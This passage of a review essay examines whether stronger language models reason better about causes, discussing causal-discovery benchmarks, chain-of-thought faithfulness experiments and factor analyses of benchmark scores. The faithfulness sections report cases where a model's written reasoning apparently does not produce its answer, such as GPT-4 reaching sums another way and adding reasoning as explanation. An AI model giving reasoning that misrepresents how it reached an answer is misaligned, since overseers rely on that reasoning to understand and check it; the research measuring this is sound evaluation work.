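where B limits how heavily the predictor can weight any feature of the text and κ limits the size of the features. Descriptions get longer as variables are added, but the decisive difference may still be only a few words. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables. Going from 6 variables to 24 would then cut the largest possible difference to a quarter.

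The limit applies only if training leaves the model's internal features almost unchanged. Networks that change their features can learn to give great weight to a few words, such as "not". The proof therefore doesn't show that stronger language models must fail. The paper's main example is also faulty. It presents a chain and a fork with the same middle variable as having identical descriptions but requiring opposite answers. The graphs are Markov equivalent, and the task asks what holds in every graph that fits the description, so a given claim has only one right answer.

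They address this by breaking the problem up. The language model proposes candidate graphs, and a separate program sends it simple questions, such as whether setting A would change D. The program then raises the probability of the graphs that agree with each answer. The table shows F1 on an existing test with up to six variables, with weaker models listed first.

| Model | Asked directly | With the questioning program |
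|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, long reasoning | 32.8 | 92.1 |
| GLM-5.1, long reasoning | 34.2 | 93.2 |

Both columns rise with model strength, and the right-hand one rises three times as much. Stronger models seem better at the small questions, even where they do little better on the large one. But the size of the gain is doubtful. When asked directly, GLM-5.1 answered only 37.5% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than chance and well below the 64.6% of the much older GPT-4. A poor prompt or a marking problem could explain that. On a larger test with up to 24 variables, the right answer is always no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%.

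Roy and Parbhoo call these questions interventions, but nobody performs an experiment, and the model answers from the same written description. That description can't distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. Their proof that the method finds the true graph assumes that the model's answers are right more often than not, but nothing in the description could make that true for Markov equivalent graphs. The gains are better evidence that dividing a problem into steps helps than that experiments do.

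### Repairing a failing system

Outside a laboratory, people often want to find the one or two causes that matter, not the whole causal graph. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a failing production system and 15 experiments to find out how to fix it. In one case, a greenhouse's yield has dropped because irrigation runs 12 times a day instead of about 26. Canopy temperature and soil moisture vary with yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Some treatments reduce the damage without removing its cause.

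The agent has about 25 controls to choose from. The program assigns their causal roles at random, so knowing about farming doesn't help the agent tell which one matters. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best fix's improvement. The agent must also identify a sign of the hidden cause, the misleading correlations and the direction of each effect. The table shows the percentage of 54 systems in which each model reached each stage on its first run.

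| Model | Tested a true cause by itself | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

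The GPT-6 models almost always tested a true cause, and their failures mostly came from missing the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Weaker models often never tested a true cause by itself. This suggests that stronger models choose better experiments, but the pattern isn't consistent, since Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, tested true causes more often than Opus. Scores also vary a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's score for both fixing and explaining was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same systems.

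Across all 12 models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account. Even when agents have to act, they can reach a right answer without a right causal model. They can find by trial and error that a control works and still be wrong about which correlations were misleading.

A simple script fixed 51% of the systems, nearly as many as the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53% over three runs. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for a good dose. It had the advantage of keeping all its data, while the models had access only to their latest result and their own notes unless they reloaded earlier data with code. With the full history of the conversation, Astra's score for both fixing and explaining rose from 41% to 56%. Neither the script nor any model could reliably handle systems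 with two independent causes, where the best rate was 6%.

Chen and colleagues also ran a second test where the question specifies the comparison or decision to make, which leaves the agent less to work out. Newer versions did better on this test. In a setup that separates planning, coding and interpretation, Claude Opus rose from 71% for version 4.6 to 94% for version 5.5, and Claude Sonnet from 69% to 91%. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% in that setup, about the same as GPT-4o, but 77% when a single prompt handled everything. The test therefore partly measures how well a model works with the software around it.

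In ten of the 70 tasks, agents must list all the causes or all the effects of a variable, which is close to a direct test of recall, the share of true causal relations that a model finds. Averaged over all the models, accuracy for agents that could not run code fell from 63% with 10 variables to 20% with 30. But the correct list is empty in seven of the ten tasks, which favors models that rarely claim a causal relation. These tasks are too few and too skewed toward empty lists to measure recall.

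### Knowing when the data can't answer

A data analyst also has to recognise when the available records can't answer a question, as when the hospital never recorded severity. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this by including some questions that the model should decline to answer. Each task comes with a story about an invented system and usually a file of imperfect measurements.

All 12 models recovered the causal graph almost perfectly, but the story implies the graph, so this task tests reading comprehension. The models differed much more in judging whether the graph and the data could answer the question. The table compares older and newer models from three developers on the harder of two exams. The middle column gives the percentage of the 97 questions marked right or wrong that a model got right in all three runs. The last column gives the typical error in the model's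 numerical estimates.

| Model | Right in all three runs | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.6% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.4% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.2% | 0.21 |
| Kimi K3 | 54.6% | 0.22 |

The newer GPT and Claude models improved on both measures. Kimi K3 got fewer questions right than the older K2.6, and its error was almost the same. The researchers removed tasks that Fable 5.1 refused on safety grounds, which may have helped Fable slightly.

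On the more realistic exam, most of the difference in pass rates came from how often models abstained on unanswerable questions. On the harder exam, models also differed in how often they answered the answerable questions correctly and how often they abstained unnecessarily. Even some good models, which answered nearly every answerable question correctly, abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

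The most common reasoning error was to claim that the question could be answered from the graph when it couldn't, usually because the model relied on an instrument. This is a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment, like assignment to the drug in the CLadder question about freckles. Dividing the change in freckles by the change in drug-taking gives the drug's average effect on the people whose behaviour the assignment changed. It gives the average effect for everyone only under further assumptions, such as that the drug affects everyone equally. Leban and colleagues don't grant those assumptions, so a model that applies the familiar formula is marked wrong. Some of these errors may therefore come from applying a textbook method too readily rather than from misreading the graph.

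The models were also overconfident in their numerical answers. They had to give ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but every model's ranges contained it less often than that. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred close to the true effect but was too narrow.

Benchmarks built from published research would mostly miss these failures. CauSciBench, for instance, draws on published studies and textbooks as well as synthetic data, and Leban and colleagues describe it as scoring the choice of method and the resulting estimate. Researchers seldom publish questions that their data couldn't answer. In the empirical sources that Leban and colleagues used to design their exam, 99.6% of cases had an answer, so a model that never abstained would lose almost no points.

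## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

"Causal structure" in a model's reasoning can mean the causal relations that the reasoning describes, such as severity affecting both who gets the drug and who recovers. It can also mean the effect of the reasoning on the answer. The reasoning has such an effect if the model would have answered differently after writing something else.

Whether a model's written reasoning is correct is separate from whether it affects the answer. In *CausalT5k*, models often correctly described the flaw in a causal claim but still didn't reject the claim, so the description had no visible effect on the answer. Now suppose a model writes that 58% of the hospital's patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 62% of those who didn't, and therefore advises against the drug. If swapping the two figures would reverse its advice, the answer depends on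 the reasoning, but the model has mistaken an association for an effect.

### Changing the reasoning, then the prompt

Researchers control everything a model reads before it answers, so they can measure this dependence by experiment. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, treat the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer as three variables in a causal graph. They test for an arrow from reasoning to answer by keeping the prompt fixed, replacing the numbers in the reasoning with random digits, and having the model answer from the altered text. They test for an arrow from prompt to answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and either rewording the instructions or adding a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is 12". The problem stays the same, so the hint should not change the answer if the model works from its reasoning.

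Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, applied this method to five ordinary models and five reasoning models. Each model did six kinds of mathematics and logic tasks, giving 30 model-task combinations per group. The last two columns show how those combinations divide among the four possible structures.

| Structure | Altered reasoning lowers accuracy | Misleading hint lowers accuracy | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
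|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | No | No | 27% | 3% |

Fu and colleagues regard the causal chain as ideal. DeepSeek-R1 had this structure on multiplication. Altering its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, while a misleading hint lowered it only to 98.2%. GPT-4 had the common-cause structure on addition. Altering its reasoning barely changed its accuracy (from 99.8% to 99.4%), but a hint lowered it to 82.6%. GPT-4 seems to have reached the total some other way and added the reasoning as an explanation.

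These labels are crude, because "yes" means only that an effect was statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 also counts as a causal chain on a set of logic exam questions, although altering its reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 80.7% to 74.0%. Sample size also affects the labels. Altering GPT-4's reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 8 points on a logic test with 600 questions, labelled "causal chain", and 5 points on another with 204, labelled "isolation". Fu and colleagues compare isolation to reciting memorised answers.

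Reasoning models usually write a long exploratory passage, then a shorter set of steps, then the answer. Altering DeepSeek-R1's exploratory passage barely changed its multiplication accuracy (from 99.0% to 98.8%). But the researchers left the shorter steps intact, and the exploratory passage may affect the answer by shaping those steps, just as a drug may affect recovery by lowering the amount of virus.

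### Model size and reinforcement learning

The earlier study by Bao and colleagues covered two sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task were causal chains, two for GPT-3.5 and two for GPT-4, although GPT-4's average accuracy was 41% higher. On addition problems, 74% of GPT-4's incorrect workings led to correct totals, a higher share than GPT-3.5's. Bao and colleagues concluded that increasing model size alone does not strengthen the causal structure. However, the counts depend on the method. In the later study, which altered the reasoning and the prompt in fewer ways, the larger Llama model had two causal chains instead of none.

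How a model is trained seems to matter more than its size. Fu and colleagues compared three models built from the same base model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained to follow instructions and the version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning each had causal chains on three of the six tasks. QwQ-32B, trained mainly with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, had them on five. A model with 7 billion parameters that was also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had them on three, as many as the larger one.

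To see what this kind of reinforcement learning changes, Fu and colleagues used it to train two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One model had already been trained to follow instructions, and the other was a base model, which had only been pre-trained. The table gives each effect as the percentage of its original accuracy that the model lost, averaged over the six tasks.

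| Model | Causal chains | Effect of altered reasoning | Effect of misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained, before | 1 of 6 | 61.2% | 7.5% |
| Instruction-trained, after | 4 of 6 | 58.7% | 5.5% |
| Base, before | 0 of 6 | 41.2% | 56.0% |
| Base, after | 2 of 6 | 64.9% | 15.4% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that the number of tasks classified as causal chains rose from one to four, but the effects used to classify them hardly changed. The instruction-trained model's answers depended slightly less on its reasoning after training. Three tasks became causal chains because the hint's effect was no longer statistically significant, and on one of them it had fallen only from 3.1% to 1.9%. On addition, the hint's effect grew from 7.2% to 20.4%.

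The base model gained fewer causal chains but changed far more, with its dependence on its written reasoning rising by 24 points. Most of that rise came from addition, where the effect of altering the reasoning went from 5% to 98%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make answers depend more on written reasoning, at least in a model that makes little use of it at first. It can also have the opposite effect. In the causal calculations set by Lu and colleagues, the smallest model stopped calculating altogether after reinforcement learning.

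There is better evidence that reinforcement learning makes models harder to distract. When Fu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems, the instruction-trained model lost 39% of its accuracy before reinforcement learning and about 17% after.

### Making a change and undoing it

Another test examines the causal relations that a model's reasoning describes. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, invents a change to the situation and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if the third answer matches the first.

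In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Phi-4 calculated that 25 were OLED. It then added a promotion to the problem that sold five more smart TVs without changing the total, and answered 20. When it cancelled the promotion, it answered 25 again, so it passed the test.

The third question should be the same as the first, so both should have the same correct answer. Researchers can therefore run the test on any set of problems without supplying the correct answers or writing and solving a counterfactual version of each problem.

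Lin and colleagues tested six open models, two each from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families. On school mathematics, most of the models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised problems. On questions about short computer programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy, and the two Llama models had by far the largest gaps. On competition mathematics, every model scored low on both measures. More accurate models were not always more consistent, but all six are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models.

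Lin and colleagues also used the test as a filter, having each model try again until its first and last answers matched. This took about four attempts on average. The filter raised accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition. When the added information was irrelevant, the filter helped the Llama and Phi models but helped Qwen3 only if the prompt left out the worked examples. It helped the Llama models on altered computer programs but made the others worse.

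A model can fail this test for reasons unrelated to its causal understanding. Qwen3 8B worked out that a woman on holiday who uses an ounce of sunscreen an hour would need four bottles. It then changed the rate to an ounce every two hours and got two bottles. To undo this change, it went back to hourly use but also doubled the size of the bottles, and got two again. All three calculations were correct, and the model failed only because it had not properly undone its own change.

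A language model can also pass the test with a wrong causal model. Suppose the question is what proportion of the hospital's patients would recover if everyone took the drug. A language model that confuses observing with intervening answers 58%, the recovery rate among patients who happened to take it. If the question is changed so that nobody takes the drug, it answers 62%. When the question is changed back, it answers 58% again and passes. The correct answers are 70% if everyone takes the drug and 50% if nobody does, so the language model gets even the direction of the effect wrong.

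Llama 3.2 3B passed despite a different kind of error. One problem was to find a man's age, counting it as 0 unless he was at least 63 years older than another person. He was only five years older, so the answer was 0. The model compared his age, 55, with 63, treated 55 as the larger number, and answered 55. It later failed to undo its own change and repeated 55. Lin and colleagues had deliberately trained this version for too long with consistency as the reward, and it had apparently learned to repeat its first answer. Asking the three questions separately would prevent such repetition, but it wouldn't catch the error about the hospital, because a mistaken causal model gives the same wrong answer each time.

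### Whether stronger models depend more on their reasoning

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reports that dependence on written reasoning rises steeply with capability. The 25 models had to track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from it. The final answers matched the altered arrangement 16% to 18% of the time for the smallest Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 billion parameters, and 97% to 100% of the time for the 14-billion-parameter models.

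But a model has to perform all the remaining swaps correctly to produce a matching answer, and small models often can't. When they didn't follow the alteration, they mostly gave another wrong answer. No model went back to the true arrangement more than 6% of the time, so even the weak ones showed little sign of working independently of what they had written. Xin also did a separate count of only the problems where a model's own steps were correct up to the alteration. The rise was smaller but still large, from about 40% to nearly 100%. This only partly solves the problem, because a small model can still make mistakes in later steps.

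The results without written steps are easier to interpret. With four or more swaps, even the most capable models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, so they needed written steps. With only two swaps, accuracy on immediate answers rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. Stronger models can solve more of the easy problems without written steps, which Xin uses to explain why Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning.

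Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also find that how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with how hard the task is for the model. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, and had it continue from there. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

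| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma and was misled more often on all three kinds of task. On a given task, the stronger of these two models therefore depended less on its written steps. The type of error doesn't explain the difference between tasks, because wrong numbers misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on school mathematics but 64.5% on harder arithmetic. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, since human checkers found fewer errors in a sample of Gemma's answers than the automatic marking had, but the order of the three tasks stayed the same.

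The DeepSeek model, which learned to write long reasoning, was rarely misled by an inserted error, even where its ordinary accuracy was low. It may have ignored the error, or it may have corrected it, which would be a sign of careful reasoning. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but its verdicts changed drastically with the wording of its instructions.

Much larger models also differ widely. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models. On school mathematics, a deletion changed the answer 88% of the time for o4-mini, but 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A group of small models averaged 55%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But they acknowledge that they classified one of the low-scoring models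 as lacking such training based on its behavior, which makes that part of the argument circular. They also cite Han and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made written reasoning less faithful.

Deleting one sentence at a time can fail to show that a model depends on its reasoning as a whole. Kimi K2.5 scored 94 points higher on mathematics when it wrote out its reasoning, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. In a medical example from Claude Opus, the diagnosis appears in the last of eleven steps, so a reader who lost an earlier step could still copy the conclusion. A strong model that checks its work or repeats its findings will score low on this test even if it relies on what it wrote.

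How much the answer depends on the written reasoning can also vary within one piece of reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning short after each sentence and had the model answer at once. They used only problems where writing out the reasoning had made the model much more confident in its answer. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers then changed a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. Its answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when the changes came before the point where it had settled, and in 95% when they came after. Much of the later text consisted of doubts and rechecking that had little effect on the answer.

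Dependence on written reasoning therefore does not rise steadily with capability. It is strongest on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and stronger models have fewer of these. Training also matters. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures the influence of written reasoning inside models and finds that this influence does not increase with scale without specific training for reasoning.

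### Whether causal relations guide the answers

The fourth premise of the argument is that the relations a model recovers guide its answers about interventions and counterfactuals. This can be true even if the written reasoning doesn't produce the answer. A strong model might apply the hospital's graph internally, reach 70%, and only then write out the calculation. The graph would still have guided its answer. So if a model's answers depend only weakly on its written reasoning, that isn't evidence against the premise.

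It does make correct causal explanations much weaker evidence for the premise. A correct explanation beside a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the relations it described, and inferring that it did is least safe for strong models on easy questions. Showing that the answer depends strongly on the written reasoning isn't enough either, since the model that advises against the drug follows its reasoning faithfully to the wrong conclusion.

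A more direct test would alter a causal statement in the reasoning instead of a digit. Suppose a model has written that severity affects who gets the drug and concluded that the drug raises recovery by 20 points. A researcher could change the statement to say that the drug affects severity, remove the later steps, and have the model continue. If the model uses the altered statement, it should now conclude that the drug lowers recovery by 4 points. If it still answers 20, it may be ignoring the statement, or it may have rejected the statement because it contradicts the question. Researchers could rule out the second explanation with invented variables and a question that doesn't specify which variable affects the other. Running this test on weak and strong models would show whether the causal relations models write down influence their answers more as capability rises.

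## Separating causal ability from general capability

Stronger models interpret long questions more accurately, make fewer arithmetic mistakes and follow instructions more closely. These improvements would raise scores on nearly every causal test, including tests with invented variables that no model could have memorised. A rise in causal scores with capability therefore doesn't by itself show that models have become better at anything specifically causal.

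The objection has the same form as the confounding in the hospital's records. General capability is a common cause of scores on causal tests and scores on everything else, so the two rise together although neither affects the other. The dispute is about whether general capability also raises causal scores indirectly, by improving causal ability, which means knowing which causal relations hold and reasoning correctly from them. A chart of causal scores against model size doesn't show whether this happens, because the direct effect alone would make the scores rise. The placeholders that Yu and Zhou used control only for a narrower problem, the help that models get from familiar variable names.

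### Matched questions

The most direct control pairs every causal question with a non-causal one of the same length, format and arithmetic. Suppose a causal question asks what percentage of a hospital's patients would recover if everyone took a drug, and the right answer is 70%. A model that confuses intervening with observing would answer 58%.

A matching question could describe a college with 500 evening students, 50% of whom pass an exam, and 500 day students, 90% of whom pass. It could add that 80% of the students who enrolled by post are evening students, then ask what proportion of all students pass. The right answer is again 70%, and a careless reader who uses the postal figure as a weight gets 58%. The college question requires the same steps as the drug question, except for realising that giving everyone the drug changes the mix of patients who take it.

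Suppose a weak model scores 60% on a set of causal questions and 60% on their non-causal partners, while a stronger model scores 85% and 84%. The causal score has risen by 25 points, but the non-causal score has risen by 24, so only one point of the gain is specific to causation:

(85 − 60) − (84 − 60) = 1.

Economists use the same calculation, called difference-in-differences, to estimate a policy's effect. They compare the change in a group the policy covers with the change in a group it doesn't. The key assumption, according to *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), is parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed equally without the policy. Here, this means both scores would have risen equally if causal ability had stayed the same.

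One point is well within sampling error. With 1,000 questions of each kind, each of the four scores has a standard error of between 1.1 and 1.5 points, and the combined figure has a standard error of 2.7. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −4 to +6 points, so the models' causal ability might have improved a little, stayed the same or got worse. Distinguishing one point from zero would take nearly 30,000 questions of each kind. Giving both models the same questions helps, but the standard error would still be 1.9 points even if the stronger model correctly answered every question the weaker one did. 1,000 questions of each kind are still enough to conclude that most of the 25-point rise can't be specific to causation, because the interval's upper end is only about 6 points.

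The two sets of questions should also start at about the same score. Suppose the non-causal questions were easier and the score on them rose from 80% to 94%. The calculation would then attribute 11 points to causal ability. But the odds of a correct answer would have multiplied by 3.8 on the causal questions and by 3.9 on the others, so measured by odds, performance on the causal questions improved slightly less. Both sets also need equally new material and the same proportion of questions whose correct answer is yes, or contamination and response bias could create a difference.

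Lu and colleagues come close to this design, because their association and intervention questions use the same kind of ten-variable graph and require answers in the same form. Larger models did better on both, so at least some of the improvement was not specific to interventions. The two kinds of question aren't exactly matched, since the association questions usually take more calculation.

*METER* offers a rougher control for reading ability. Above 4 billion parameters, larger versions of Qwen3 improved on counterfactuals but barely improved on causes stated in the same passages. Better reading of explicit statements can't easily explain that difference, but better general reasoning could, because the counterfactual questions also require more reasoning of every kind.

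### Several scores from one answer

Researchers can also grade each step of an answer separately. A model that answers 58% for the hospital has used the wrong formula but calculated correctly, while one that writes 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% has the right formula but makes an arithmetic error. Grading only the final number would mark both answers wrong, and a stronger model could then score higher just by being better at arithmetic.

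Sawarni and colleagues applied this idea to 174 questions about data from published political science papers and textbooks. GPT-5.3 had to describe a research design as well as estimate an effect. It named the right general strategy for 81.0% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 37.9%. Yet 83.3% of its estimates fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. They conclude that the details of research design limit the model's performance more than computation does.

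The 37.9% figure probably understates GPT-5.3's causal ability. Two repeated errors appear in 52 of the 108 faulty designs. In 28 of them, the model chose the right strategy for data with a cutoff, such as the vote share needed to win a seat, but gave the effect the wrong technical name. In the other 24, it misclassified an observational study as a randomised trial, all concerning the same programme of home visits to young children. The second error is a serious causal mistake, but the test counts nearly the same mistake 24 times.

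*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) separates four stages: recognising a suitable method, specifying the design, writing code that runs, and recovering the right estimate. On 100 simulated problems, the share of acceptable estimates ranged from 10% to 88% across seven models. Ranking the models by how often their code ran gave a similar order to ranking them by their share of acceptable estimates (a rank correlation of 0.81). Much of the difference between models on this test therefore came from their ability to produce working code, which is consistent with the common-cause objection. Of the 426 programs that ran, 15.5% gave a wrong estimate or none that the researchers could extract.

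In a separate experiment with nine models and 23 problems, Zhang and colleagues replaced each model's own design with a reference design. The share of runs with both the right estimate and the right standard error rose from 15.0% to 51.5%. Faulty designs evidently caused many of the failures, but nearly half of the runs failed even with the reference design. The reference design also specified matters such as units and the form of the standard error, so some of the gain is unrelated to causation. On the two newest problems, only models from the family that had helped write the reference designs benefited.

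Scoring the study design separately from the code prevents a coding error from counting as a causal one. The design score still depends on reading ability, because a model that overlooks a sentence about how patients got the drug will choose the wrong design even if it understands confounding well.

### Adjusting for a general index

A matched question controls only for the skills its author thought of. Regression on a general index is broader. The researcher fits a line to the scores of many models,

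causal score = a + b × index + residual,

and studies the residuals, which show how far each model is above or below the score expected for its general strength. If the line predicts 80 and a model scores 84, its residual is 4. One such residual means little. If the same models stood above the line on several unrelated causal tests, that would suggest an ability the index misses.

The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 8B at 115 with a 90% interval from 104 to 121, and Llama 3.1 70B at 125 with an interval from 120 to 127, so even these two intervals overlap slightly. Noise in the index flattens the fitted line. If a fifth of the variation in the index were noise, the slope would be about a fifth too shallow, and stronger models would tend to score above the line on every test. This leftover general capability could easily be mistaken for causal ability, so a careful study would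 look for the same pattern on non-causal tests.

A single index may also leave out real differences between models. One analysis found two main dimensions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses essentially the same data, describes the second as "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models. A causal test that requires a lot of code would give Claude models positive residuals simply because they are strong at coding.

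Adjusting for the index also narrows the question to whether causal ability varies independently of general capability. The claim is that greater general capability leads models to identify more causal relations, but the regression removes any such effect along with everything else that rises with general capability. If all the residuals were zero, models of equal general capability would have equal causal scores, but stronger models could still identify far more causal relations than weaker ones.

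### What factor analyses have found

Factor analysis looks for such abilities in the pattern of scores across many tests. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error:

x = Lf + e,

where x lists a model's test scores, f its levels on the hidden factors, L the weights (called loadings) and e whatever is peculiar to each test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains what a distinct mathematical ability would require. Mathematics tests should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with tests of history. The same standard applies to causation.

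*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 1,500 models on six benchmarks and found three linked abilities. General problem-solving affects instruction-following, which affects mathematics. The "causal" in the title refers to these effects between abilities, and none of the three is an ability to reason about causes. The structure also fits only models built on four base models. Training Qwen2.5-7B on an instruction-following test raised its mathematics score from 0.23 to 0.28, but the same training left Llama 3 8B's at 0.05.

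This analysis could not have found a causal ability because none of its six benchmarks tested causal reasoning separately. Its only causal questions were a small part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied puzzles that entered the analysis as a single score. Kearns used the same leaderboard but split BIG-Bench Hard into 19 tasks, including "Causal judgement", which has 187 questions. Across 4,395 models, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share, and scores on that factor rose with model size.

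When the analysis allowed for scores rising with size in an S-shaped curve, the large factor split into three, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Causal judgement loaded highly on the same factor as detecting sarcasm and recognising wordplay. Kearns calls the original general factor a proxy for size and says it disappeared because the analysis included size. But a version with the same S-shaped curve and no size variable gave almost the same three factors, so the curve seems to be responsible for the split.

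Kearns also predicted each task's scores from scores on the other 18 tasks. For Causal judgement, the squared error was 0.34, compared with 0.69 when predicting from model size alone. Models that do well on tasks such as following shuffled objects or spotting sarcasm evidently tend to do better on causal judgement than their size would suggest.

This is weak evidence against a separate causal ability, because an analysis with only one causal test could hardly have found anything else. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes factor analysis as separating what tests share from what is specific to each one. With only one causal test, anything purely causal goes into the error term along with the effects of the test's wording. Finding a causal factor requires at least two causal tests, and preferably several with different formats.

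Analyses of newer models also find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran an exploratory factor analysis, which doesn't specify the abilities in advance, on 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation. But when they gave a few models picture puzzles from a classic intelligence test, the scores had almost no correlation with the models' general average (0.09). So a strong general factor among popular benchmarks doesn't guarantee that scores on a new kind of test will correlate with it.

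*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether a group of benchmarks measures something distinct, and its method would suit a group of causal tests. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work. These four formed no factor of their own among the 96 model configurations with complete scores. But when Zhu withheld one of them at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, three factors predicted it slightly better than one. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the advantage was not specific to the professional ones, and it reversed with a different family of prediction methods. A group of causal tests could also form no factor of its own but still contain some information that a single index misses.

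Distinct factors appear when researchers include enough tests from one domain. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. How strictly a model refuses requests was almost unrelated to a factor that includes truthfulness. But developers largely choose how strict a model is, so strictness can vary at any level of capability, while reasoning skills are more likely to improve together.

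*CLEAR-3K* offers a hint that causal skill might lag behind general capability. It contrasts models' limited scores on causal explanations with the gains that larger models make on other reasoning tasks. Those tasks also differ from the ones in *CLEAR-3K* in difficulty and format, so the contrast doesn't show that causation explains the gap.

### Should we expect a separate ability at all?

Defenders of the claim can reply that causal reasoning may just be general reasoning applied to causal knowledge. The program that Lu and colleagues use to compute their correct answers supports this, because it turns every question into an ordinary probability calculation on a graph, which it first alters if the question involves an intervention. In the hospital example, the effect of severity on recovery is medical knowledge, which a model learns the same way it learns the names of bones. If this view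 is right, stronger models would identify more causal relations because they know more and reason better, so the absence of a causal factor is no evidence against the claim.

A proponent of a separate causal ability can answer that choosing the right alteration is itself a skill. A model can add up probabilities perfectly and still answer 58% because it chose the wrong alteration. Factor analysis may miss this skill even with enough tests, because it uses only differences between models. If every developer improves causal reasoning and general reasoning at the same time, the two will look like one factor, even if they are as distinct as arm length and leg length, which also rise together across people.

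Training experiments can separate skills that normally improve together. For example, the small Llama that learned to write out causal graphs outscored its much stronger teacher model on CLadder. But that experiment didn't include matched non-causal problems, so the model may only have learned to set out probability calculations in order.

The sceptic, the defender and the believer in a separate ability make different predictions:

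| Test | Only reading, arithmetic and instruction-following improve | General reasoning and causal knowledge improve | A separate causal ability improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic from the wrong causal formula | As common in stronger models | Rarer, along with similar slips on non-causal questions | Rarer, even if similar non-causal slips are not |
| Residuals on different causal tests, after adjusting for an accurate index | Unrelated | Related where tests share a subject, such as medicine | Related across subjects |
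| Training on causal problems in one subject | Helps wherever the reading and arithmetic are similar | Helps equally demanding non-causal problems about as much as causal ones | Helps causal problems in other subjects more |

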